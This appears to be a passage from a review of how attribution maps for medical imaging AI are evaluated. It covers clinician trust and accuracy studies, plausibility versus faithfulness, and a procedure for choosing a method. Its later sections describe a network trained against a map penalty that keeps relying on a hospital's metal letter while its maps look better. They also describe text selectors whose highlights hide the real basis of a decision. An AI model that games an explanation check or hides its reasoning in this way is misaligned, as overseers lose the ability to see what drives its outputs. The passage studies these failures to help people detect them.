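Trust rose in 24 of 33 studies, but only two of the six that tested safety found a benefit. Both used formats designed to make clinicians question the AI, so no study in the table shows that an ordinary attribution map makes clinicians safer. With only six studies, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of safety benefits runs from about 4% to 78%, so the true rate could be close to the 73% found for trust.

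The counts for trust and accuracy look more favourable than the evidence behind them. Each study counts once, whatever the size of its effect or its panel. A rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% counts as much as one from 82.5% to 88.5%, and a panel of four counts as much as a panel of 97. A rise in trust also counts as positive whether or not the system deserved more trust, so map A in the invented example would probably count as a positive result.

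Ud Din and colleagues also accept structured plausibility ratings as measures of trust. A clinician who agrees that a map covers the tumour has judged only the map's position and may still reject the model's diagnosis. If such ratings count as trust, some of the 24 studies show only that clinicians approved of the areas the maps highlighted.

The figure for decisions also conflicts with another count in the review. Ud Din and colleagues class 21 of the 51 studies as having measured clinicians' opinions without checking whether explanations changed their diagnoses. That leaves 30 studies, but the table lists 34 with explicit results on decisions and accuracy, so at least four studies must be in both groups.

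Some of the positive results come from the AI's diagnosis rather than the explanation. One of the review's examples of a benefit is the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise appeared before anyone saw a map. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this in their detailed discussion of the study.

### What a map adds to the AI's diagnosis

That rise comes from an experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), which Ud Din and colleagues summarise. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded gliomas on 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, then 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and then 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The 5.2-point gain from the prediction was significant, but the further 0.8 points from the map could be due to chance. The six neurosurgeons in the earlier brain tumour study rated SmoothGrad highest, so even the map that a similar panel preferred made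 little difference to diagnoses.

About 31% of the changes that neurosurgeons made because of the map were wrong, and this figure can be used to estimate roughly how often the map changed a reading. Thirty-five people reading 25 scans make 875 readings, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points is seven more correct readings. If the surgeons chose between two grades, every change either corrected a reading or made it wrong. With 69% of changes right and 31% wrong, a net gain of seven correct readings takes about 18 changes, or about 2% of all readings.

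The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Suppose the map's effect on accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across surgeons (an invented figure). By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study of 35 surgeons could reliably detect a gain of about 2.8 points, but detecting a gain of 0.8 points would take about 440 surgeons. The fixed order is also a problem, because the surgeons saw the map only after considering the scan twice.

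The effect of an attribution map is easily confused with that of other information shown alongside it. In a mammography study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2023) report that radiologists' accuracy rose by 2.8% when they saw a map together with the AI's certainty. The map alone did not improve accuracy, and the radiologists considered it the least useful form of help. Whether they changed a diagnosis depended mostly on how certain the AI was. Ud Din and colleagues list the 2.8% rise among the positive results for attribution maps.

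These radiologists found the maps unintuitive because the colour lay mainly along the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked at features of the lesion. The maps may well have been faithful, since a network can recognise a mass by its edge, but they still didn't help the radiologists. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't make a map useful either.

Two other studies in the review also found no benefit. Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) added coloured maps to AI predictions for 16 orthopaedists, whose accuracy did not improve. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps during live use, as they read chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They received the maps and predictions together, so the effect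 of the maps can't be isolated. The result still suggests that a system that is accurate in tests can have little influence in a busy department, where doctors also know the patient's symptoms and other test results.

### Trust that stays level while accuracy falls

Rezaeian and colleagues increased the amount of information step by step. Their 28 clinicians, of whom 17 were radiologists, diagnosed ten images without AI and then ten with each of four displays. These are the averages from the researchers' statistical model, with trust and agreement on five-point scales:

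| Display | Trust | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis only | 3.03 | 3.22 | 73.6% |
| Plus a probability for each diagnosis | 2.98 | 3.17 | 74.1% |
| Plus the location of the tumour | 3.09 | 3.26 | 66.3% |
| Plus areas of high and low confidence | 2.89 | 3.08 | 66.8% |

Trust was highest and diagnostic accuracy lowest with the same display. The differences in trust were not significant, but the two drops in accuracy of about 7 points were. Measuring trust alone would not have revealed any problem with showing the tumour's location.

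The clinicians were still more accurate with any of the four displays than without AI, so the result is evidence against adding the location, but not against using the AI.

Showing the location may not have caused the drop. All clinicians went through the displays in the same order, so they may have been tired by the third. Each display also came with only ten images, so one more AI error in the third batch could alone have lowered accuracy by several points. Rezaeian and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, so it is unclear whether the clinicians accepted more wrong suggestions or rejected more correct ones. Ud Din and colleagues count the study as one of the two with negative results for safety, but a drop in overall accuracy doesn't establish over-reliance.

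In addition, a separate network trained to find the edges of tumours drew the overlay. The overlay showed where that network located the tumour, not what the classifier used, so it was not an attribution map. The experiment is still relevant because clinicians may use an attribution map in the same way, to locate the disease.

People are also poor judges of how well they understand such displays, as Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) found in the study of 27 ophthalmologists mentioned earlier. Ud Din and colleagues cite this as evidence that clinicians' own reports overestimate both their understanding and the clinical benefit. The ophthalmologists' results directly support the claim about understanding. The claim about clinical benefit is plausible, since someone who misreads a map is unlikely to benefit from it, but confirming it would require testing clinicians' diagnoses.

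### When the AI is wrong

The largest test of attribution maps against wrong advice comes from mammography. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists assessed 15 mammograms and gave each breast a BI-RADS category, making 30 decisions each and 2,760 in total. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made eight of the 30 wrong, but the radiologists believed the advice came from a real AI system.

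The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Overall they got 64% right, less than the 73% they would have got by copying every suggestion. The experiment had no group without AI, so part of the gap between 78% and 28% could be because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. But radiologists also tended to choose too high a category when the suggestion was too high, and too low a category when it was too low.

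Three of the seven groups differed in the explanations available to them. One saw only the suggestions, another could also open an attribution map, and the third could open both the map and a chart of case attributes such as the shape and margin of the mass. The three groups' errors did not differ significantly. The other four groups all had access to both explanations and differed in what they had been told about AI beforehand, which means many of the 2,760 decisions cannot be used to test whether maps help. If the groups were about the same size, each had about 13 radiologists. A comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so a moderate effect of the maps could have been missed.

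The radiologists opened the maps in 83% of the cases where they could. The most common sequence, in 52% of cases, was to open the map before the AI's suggestion. Radiologists who did this had not yet seen a suggestion for the map to explain, so they were probably using it to decide where to look.

A senior radiologist drew the maps by hand, colouring the areas most likely to be abnormal. The maps were therefore plausible by design, but they couldn't be faithful because there was no model. The experiment shows that readers can follow wrong advice even when an expert has marked where disease is likely to be. A computed map would often be less precise, but unlike the drawings, it could reveal that a model had relied on the wrong part of the image.

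A 2022 experiment compared two kinds of explanation for diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. It involved 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with simulated advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Half of the explanations were local, meaning specific to the image, and put boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others were global and showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Each physician saw only one kind.

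| | Boxes on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Based on these figures, boxes would be the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

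The researchers also calculated "simple trust", a measure of how quickly physicians brought their diagnosis into line with the advice. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians considered the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in their behavior.

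Radiologists had drawn the boxes, as in the mammography study. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it shows that boxes worked better than typical examples, but not that they worked better than no explanation.

In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. Ud Din and colleagues describe this study but left it out of their counts because people, not an algorithm, had designed the explanations. The physicians may have recognised unsafe advice from other information and seen no need to consult the explanation, but in that case the explanation wasn't acting as the safety check its designers may have intended.

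An agreement rate alone does not show whether clinicians follow an AI too readily. Ud Din and colleagues report that the ten clinicians in a study by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) followed the AI 86% of the time. In one passage they apply this figure to cases where the AI had deliberately been made to give wrong answers, and in another to the AI's predictions in general. That rate would be alarming for the deliberately wrong answers, but could be sensible for predictions in general, depending on how often the AI was right.

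### Where maps have helped

Some experiments favour explanations that show where to look. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports that physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays did better with explained advice when it was correct. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a system with Grad-CAM maps that grades narrowing of the carotid artery on ultrasound videos. Ud Din and colleagues class this as one of four studies in real or nearly real clinical use, and report a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres. They also mention a 2025 study in which nine clinicians became more accurate at recognising a rare cause of brain haemorrhage on CT, but rate its risk of bias as high.

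One difference between these results and the null results is the comparison used. If clinicians work first without AI and then with both AI and maps, any gain includes the effect of the AI's diagnosis. In the neurosurgeons' experiment, attributing that whole gain to the maps would have put their effect at 6 points instead of 0.8. Ud Din and colleagues give no figures that would separate the effect of the maps from that of the diagnosis in the carotid study.

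A study's results also depend on whether its AI made mistakes. Explanations that encourage clinicians to follow the AI's advice look good in a test where the advice is correct, as map A would have if the AI had been perfect. The finding about physicians who aren't X-ray specialists applies only to correct advice.

The task matters as well. In the experiment with 220 physicians, the advantage of boxes when the advice was correct was greatest for a broken rib (64% correct against 46%) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% against 80%). There was no advantage for pneumonia in the right upper lung (94% against 96%). A possible explanation is that boxes help with findings that are easy to overlook but easy to confirm once pointed out, such as a broken rib, and not with a large opacity, which is easy to see but hard to identify. The numbers for single cases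 are small, but this explanation would also fit the neurosurgeons' results, since they could presumably find the glioma without help and had to decide on its grade.

Research with photographs shows a similar pattern. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. On ordinary photographs, mostly of familiar things, a simple rule that accepted the label whenever the classifier was confident enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the classifier's confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw an attribution map did better still, at 6 to 8 points above the rule. On photographs of dog breeds, people did worse than the rule with or without a map. Few people can tell the breeds apart, so a map showing them where to look is of little use.

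Clinicians can usually judge what is in an image, but they also need some sign of when the AI is wrong. *Fool Me Once?*, the experiment with 85 clinical participants, found that explanations improved performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both wrong. Flawed explanations of correct advice made participants perform worse, and correct explanations of wrong advice misled them into agreeing with the AI. The map of the meningioma that a classifier called a glioma could likewise have misled a reader into accepting the wrong diagnosis.

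A useful attribution map would look convincing when the AI is right and odd when it is wrong. None of the 16 attribution methods in the brain tumour study produced such maps. This may be why attribution maps so rarely improve the diagnoses of clinicians who can already see the AI's answer.

A map that improves decisions may not be faithful to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment included a control map, made by a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and uses no information from the classifier. On ordinary photographs, people who saw this map also did 6 to 8 points better than the rule. Across all the pictures, including some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, accuracy did not differ significantly between the control and the two real attribution methods. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the pointing game and intersection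 over union were poor predictors of how well people performed with a map, so measuring how well a map matches an expert's marking cannot replace testing the decisions people make with it.

A hospital can use this control in its own trial. One group of clinicians would see the AI's diagnosis alone, another would see it with the attribution map, and a third would see it with an outline of the suspected lesion, drawn by a network trained to do so. If the outline helps as much as the attribution map, the benefit comes from showing clinicians where to look, and the hospital can provide that without claiming to explain the diagnosis.

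## Using expert ratings to choose and design clinical models

Most hospitals can't run a trial like that for every attribution method, so they use ratings to narrow down the candidates. Researchers disagree about whether ratings should influence the choice at all.

### The case for plausible maps

In their brain tumour study, Jin and colleagues argue that clinicians can't follow a network's arithmetic but can judge whether a map makes medical sense. They treat a plausible map as support for the diagnosis and an odd one as a warning of an error. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes plausibility for the more modest reason that people find an explanation easier to interpret and accept when it matches their expectations.

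The argument about catching errors works only if maps look worse when the model is wrong. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, who ran the brain tumour study, made this a condition in the 2023 guidelines for clinical explainable AI that they wrote with Fatehi. The guidelines recommend that developers first choose the form of an explanation by how understandable and clinically relevant it is, then choose the method by its truthfulness (their word for faithfulness), computing time and "informative plausibility". A method meets this last criterion if a clinician's opinion of the map helps to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

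So far, attribution methods have met this condition poorly. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), by the same three researchers, cites their measurements of 16 methods on brain MRI. A map's plausibility correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability the model assigned to the correct tumour grade, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

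### The case against, premise by premise

Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend that nobody select or tune an attribution method for plausibility. The practice is common. Among 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Behind this habit they find six premises, namely that plausible explanations

- are easier to understand
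- make a model more transparent
- make it more trustworthy
- meet the standard by which people judge each other's explanations
- show that the model has learned sensible features
- indicate a correct prediction.

They assume throughout that the attribution method is already reasonably faithful, so their objections apply even to methods that pass the faithfulness tests.

The premise about understanding is partly right. An implausible explanation can still be easy to understand if it is put into words. Suppose a classifier tells bees from flies by the flowers in the picture. A map that colours only the flowers confuses people, but a caption naming the flowers makes clear what the model did, even though flowers are a poor way to recognise a bee. Attribution maps usually have no caption, though, so a clinician who sees colour in an unexpected place has little help in interpreting it.

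Plausibility can't measure transparency, because two networks with identical maps get identical scores, whatever each of them does.

Human explanations are also the wrong standard for an attribution method. Jin, Li and Hamarneh compare such a method to a microscope, which is good if it shows what is on the slide, whether or not the viewer expected it. Medical knowledge is still the right standard for the classifier, as when the hospital chooses between a model that uses the lungs and one that uses the metal letter.

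If the attribution method is faithful, a plausible map can show that a model has learned sensible features. The map's plausibility is then due to the model, and switching to a method with more plausible maps does not change the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), another review, reports a similar warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

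Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept that a plausible map makes a clinician more likely to follow a particular diagnosis, but they argue that trust in the whole system may still fall, because a single convincing map for a wrong diagnosis can destroy it. Their prediction is reasonable but relies mainly on general theories of trust. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a system.

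The premise that plausible maps indicate correct predictions matters most for patients, and here the critics offer a mathematical argument. Say a clinician alone is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. The clinician either accepts the AI's diagnosis or falls back on their own, depending only on how plausible the map looks. If maps look equally good for right and wrong diagnoses, the clinician accepts the same share of both. With a share of 70%, the accuracy of the pair is

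$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.785$$

Any other share also gives a result between 75% and 80%, so the pair never beats the AI alone. Now suppose that maps look worse when the AI is wrong, and that the clinician accepts 90% of its right diagnoses but only 40% of its wrong ones. The clinician then accepts a right diagnosis in 72% of all cases and falls back on their own judgement in 20%. If they are still right in three quarters of those, the accuracy is

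$$0.72 + 0.20 \times 0.75 = 0.87$$

Real clinicians also often know when they are unsure. Suppose the same clinician is confident about half the cases and right in 95% of them, but right in only 55% of the rest. Using the AI for only the unsure half would give an accuracy of 87.5%, even with no map. The clinician and the AI together can therefore be more accurate than either alone when maps give no warning, but the maps don't contribute to that gain.

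Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to plausibility as an aim. They study text classifiers, but their argument also applies to clinical models. People explain their decisions for many reasons, and persuasion is only one. A doctor who asks why a model chose a diagnosis wants to understand the decision, not to become convinced of it. Developers who pursue plausibility give the system a goal its user doesn't share, and when the diagnosis is wrong, the persuasive explanation makes an innocent mistake more like a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue.

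Jin, Li and Hamarneh's objection is strongest against training a system to produce convincing maps. Picking the best-rated of 13 methods also favours convincing maps, but to a lesser degree. Asking clinicians for ratings is harmless in itself, and Jin and colleagues still see a use for the ratings in checking how closely plausibility tracks the model's errors or biases.

### A procedure for choosing a method

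A hospital or developer that already has a trained classifier could proceed like this:

1. Write down what the map is for and which results would rule a method out.
2. Run faithfulness tests on that classifier and drop every method that fails.
3. Ask clinicians to rate the remaining maps, for right and wrong predictions separately, with control maps mixed in.
4. Test the best one or two methods on clinicians' decisions, against the AI's diagnosis without a map.

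Faithfulness tests should come before expert ratings because a high rating doesn't make an unfaithful map faithful, and a low one may eliminate the method that would have exposed a faulty model. Wang and Wang also put faithfulness first. Lago and colleagues put plausibility earlier, which saves work if most maps are very poor but risks eliminating such a method. Testing faithfulness first also saves clinicians' time. If five of 13 methods pass, rating their maps for 60 scans takes 75 minutes at 15 seconds per map, compared with three and a quarter hours for all 13.

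Whether a map fails depends on its written purpose. A map meant to explain why the model chose drusen over macular oedema has to change with the diagnosis. A map that stays the same whatever the diagnosis might be good enough for auditing whether the model uses the edge of the film.

In the rating study, the highest average is the wrong thing to look for. Here are two methods with invented scores out of 5:

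| Method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Clinicians prefer method A's maps, but method B's maps give them a much better chance of noticing an error, so B is the better candidate as long as its maps are readable. Whether a map helps clinicians notice an error also depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. If the model finds the right lesion but gives it the wrong name, a faithful map highlights the lesion just as it would for a correct diagnosis, so no attribution method can expose the error while remaining faithful to the model.

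Decisions come last because testing them takes the most resources, often requiring dozens of clinicians to detect a modest effect. Ud Din and colleagues propose a similar progression, in which opinion surveys suffice for gathering early requirements, but deployment calls for controlled studies of diagnostic accuracy and regulatory approval calls for trials in real clinics.

### When no method passes

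If every method fails the faithfulness tests, the hospital should check the tests themselves. Wang and Wang masked photographs pixel by pixel and found that a network's accuracy fell faster when they masked pixels in random order than when they followed Grad-CAM's order. They don't conclude that random maps are better. Scattered masking probably damages the texture of the whole picture, whereas Grad-CAM's order removes one compact area at a time. If every method still fails when pixels are removed in a fairer way, the hospital should show the diagnosis without a map, perhaps with the model's certainty, or look for another classifier.

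When experts rate faithful maps poorly, the model should be investigated. Developers can keep using these maps for audits even if clinicians never see them.

A map may also pass the faithfulness tests and get good ratings without improving decisions. SmoothGrad, for example, hardly improved the decisions of the 35 neurosurgeons. Such a map takes time to read, so there is little reason to show it by default. Lowering the pass mark after seeing this result would be a mistake, because the hospital would be fitting its standard to the product.

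### Turning comments into requirements

Ratings can rank methods, but raters' comments are often more useful to a designer. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for AI in medical imaging, advises developers to involve clinicians early in the design phase, when clinicians can still discuss which explanations they need. Ud Din and colleagues observe that developers often consult clinicians only after building the explanation.

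A comment should lead to a change in the model, the display or the information next to the map. It should never lead to a change in the attribution scores themselves. Some of the comments from earlier studies show the difference:

| Comment | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Eye clinicians wanted to see where on the retina the scan was taken | Add a picture of the retina with the position marked |
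| A surgeon couldn't tell how confident the system was | Show certainty, and check that it matches the system's accuracy |
| Radiologists saw too much colour outside the diseased muscle | Cover those areas and see whether the output changes |
| A radiologist expected a more symmetrical map | Check whether the classifier uses both legs, and leave the map alone |
| Neurosurgeons read some MRI sequences far more than others | Evaluate the map on each sequence separately |

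Jin and colleagues turned the neurosurgeons' comment into a formula, the modality-specific feature importance (MSFI). For each MRI sequence $m$, take the share $s_m$ of the map's attribution that falls inside the lesion, and weight it by the importance $\varphi_m$ of that sequence:

$$\mathrm{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Suppose T1C has a weight of 0.9 and FLAIR has 0.1. A map with 20% of its T1C attribution and 90% of its FLAIR attribution inside the tumour scores

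$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

If the two shares are swapped, the score is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$. An unweighted average would be 0.55 for both maps.

To calculate the weights, Jin and colleagues blank out the tumour on different combinations of sequences, record the model's accuracy and compute Shapley values, the same averages over combinations that SHAP uses. Suppose the accuracy is 90% with the tumour visible on both sequences, 88% with T1C only, 56% with FLAIR only and 50% with neither. T1C adds 38 points if it is added first and 34 if it is added second, an average of 36. FLAIR adds 6 or 2, an average of 4. Dividing by the total of 40 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the model depended mostly on FLAIR, the weights would favour FLAIR, however little time surgeons spent reading it.

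MSFI therefore combines the surgeons' idea of ranking sequences with a ranking taken from the model and a tumour outline drawn by experts. A map that faithfully shows what the model uses still loses points if the model uses something outside that outline.

MSFI also ignores the total amount of attribution on each sequence, because it measures each share within one sequence. A map could put 1% of its attribution on T1C and 99% on FLAIR and still score 0.83, as long as 90% of the attribution on T1C fell inside the tumour. The surgeon who wanted the map to give priority to T1C would object, and MSFI alone wouldn't show why. Jin and colleagues check this with a separate measure, which adds up the positive attribution on each sequence and tests whether the sequences rank in the same order as their Shapley values. Anyone who adopts MSFI should report both measures.

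### Odd maps as a sign of a faulty model

When a map conflicts with prior knowledge, Wang and Wang blame the model. This is reasonable only if the attribution method has already passed its faithfulness tests, because the method can also be at fault, as Gilpin and colleagues warn in a passage cited by *Towards Transparent AI* (2025).

Wang and Wang illustrate how easily people could blame an attribution method for a flaw in the model. They altered photographs imperceptibly to raise the score that VGG-16 with random weights gave the correct class. The untrained network's accuracy rose from about 0.1% to 99.96%. Its Grad-CAM maps missed the objects in the photographs, which may have been correct, because the network had never learned what the objects look like. Someone who knew only the accuracy would probably have concluded that Grad-CAM was broken.

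A normal-looking map doesn't show that a model is sound either. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite an experiment in which Sun and colleagues tested six explanation methods on a classifier with a known confounder, which detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Only two methods were good at revealing the confounder. A developer can run the same kind of check by adding a small mark to all the "pneumonia" films in a training set, training a classifier on the set, confirming that it uses the mark, and seeing which methods highlight it. If a method misses the added mark, the developer can't rely on its maps to rule out other marks that they don't know about.

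### Training a model on expert markings

A developer who discovers that a classifier relies on the hospital's metal letter might try to correct it with expert markings. One way is to add a penalty to the training error for attribution outside the marked region:

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum_i (1-S_i)\,M_i^2$$

Here $M_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $S_i$ is 1 inside the marking and 0 outside, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge that such training can improve a model. The attribution method stays fixed, so the training changes the network's weights, and the network may learn features clinicians would recognise.

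But the penalty applies to the map, so a network can reduce the penalty while still relying on the letter. A gradient map shows the effect of tiny changes to the image. If the network learns to respond only to whether the letter is present, making the letter slightly fainter barely changes the output, so the gradient there is almost zero. Removing the letter could still lower the pneumonia probability from 0.80 to 0.14. The map would look much better, but the classifier would still fail at hospital B.

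Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar danger in text models made of two parts, a selector that highlights words and a predictor that sees only those words. In their invented example, a film review mentions Iran and says that the reviewer was disappointed by the film's length. The selector, trained to imitate human highlighting, classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but highlights "disappointed" for the predictor. The highlight looks reasonable but hides the role of "Iran" in the result.

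They also tested whether highlights can carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that highlights can contain information that a reader doesn't see in them. It doesn't prove that the models used the positions, and the experiment wasn't about training on human markings.

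Better maps are therefore not enough evidence that the training worked. The fine-tuned MedGemma's attention fell inside radiologists' outlines far more often than the original's, but it matched the patches that affected the answer no better. For the pneumonia classifier, the developer should remove the letter from sick patients' films, add it to healthy patients' films, and see whether the output changes. The developer should also test the classifier's accuracy at a hospital whose films have no letters.

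Experts' markings can also leave out useful evidence. Some OCT networks used the shape of the fovea, which the experts hadn't outlined, and a penalty for using anything outside the outlines might have trained them to stop. It is safer to penalise a network only for using regions that can't contain disease, such as the film's edge.

### Examples and concepts instead of maps

Some clinicians may be better off with a different kind of explanation. Example-based explanations show other images for comparison. They include counterfactuals, which are versions of the patient's image altered just enough to change the model's diagnosis. Concept-based explanations use features that clinicians have names for, such as anatomical landmarks. Ud Din and colleagues found 11 studies of the example-based kind and six of the concept-based kind, against 37 of attribution maps. These are the most favourable results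 they report:

| Explanation | Panel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images, compared with LIME and LRP maps | 118 people without medical expertise | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction |
| Similar cases | 16 | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Better accuracy, and trust that better matched the AI's reliability |
| Landmarks and image quality in pregnancy ultrasound | 46 clinicians at six hospitals | Useful in roughly three quarters of cases |
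| Concepts, compared with gradient maps | 5 gastroenterologists | Preferred for clinical relevance |
| Interactive concepts for prostate MRI | 7 radiologists | Better understanding, trust and scoring accuracy |

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. The prostate result is interesting because ten radiologists in another study of the same task rated attribution maps poorly, although the two studies had different designs.

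Other evidence is less favourable to the alternatives. The neurosurgeons surveyed by Khan and colleagues ranked a display of similar training images no higher than the plain outlines. In the experiment with 220 physicians, typical examples helped less than boxes when the AI was right. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study in which concept scores and prototypes (typical image parts learned by the model) made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. They discuss this study under attribution maps, although it tested alternatives to them.

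Similar cases and counterfactuals also need faithfulness tests when they are used as explanations. A similar case may come from a search program unrelated to the classifier. Counterfactuals are easier to check, because a developer can feed the altered image back into the model and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Achtibat and colleagues combine attribution maps with concepts in concept relevance propagation. Like LRP, the method sends relevance backwards through the network, but through only one chosen feature map at a time. This gives a separate attribution map for each internal feature, and the sum of the map's values shows how much that feature contributed. The method then finds other images in which the same feature mattered most and displays the relevant parts. For the pneumonia classifier, a radiologist might see a row of metal letters cut out of other films, which is much harder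 to misread than a red spot. A person still has to decide what the examples have in common, and the method has the weaknesses of whichever LRP rule it uses.

### Reporting the evaluation

Lago and colleagues propose a card that accompanies an explanation method, much like a data sheet. Its descriptive part covers how the method works, who will use it for which task, its known limitations and how the developer validated it. Its quantitative part has four entries:

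- consistency, or how similar the maps stay after small changes to the image
- plausibility
- faithfulness
- usefulness for the clinical task

Lago and colleagues tried it on a network that detects lesions in synthetic mammograms, using 150 images, half of them with a lesion. When they varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, the maps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable. They see this as a reason to distrust a method. It may be, but a network can also detect the same lesion from a different feature at a lower dose, and a faithful map should then change. A method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly consistent without being faithful. They evaluated the first three entries but did not test usefulness, so their example provides no evidence about clinicians' decisions.

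CLIX-M (clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics), also from 2025, is a checklist for evaluating explanations in clinical decision support. Like the card, it can make gaps in an evaluation easier to spot, but a completed checklist is only as reliable as the studies used to fill it in.

For a rating study, the card should give the exact question raters were asked, the size and specialty of the panel, separate average ratings for right and wrong predictions, and the scores of the control maps. An average of 3.6 out of 5 is hard to interpret if the card omits that an edge detector scored 3.4.
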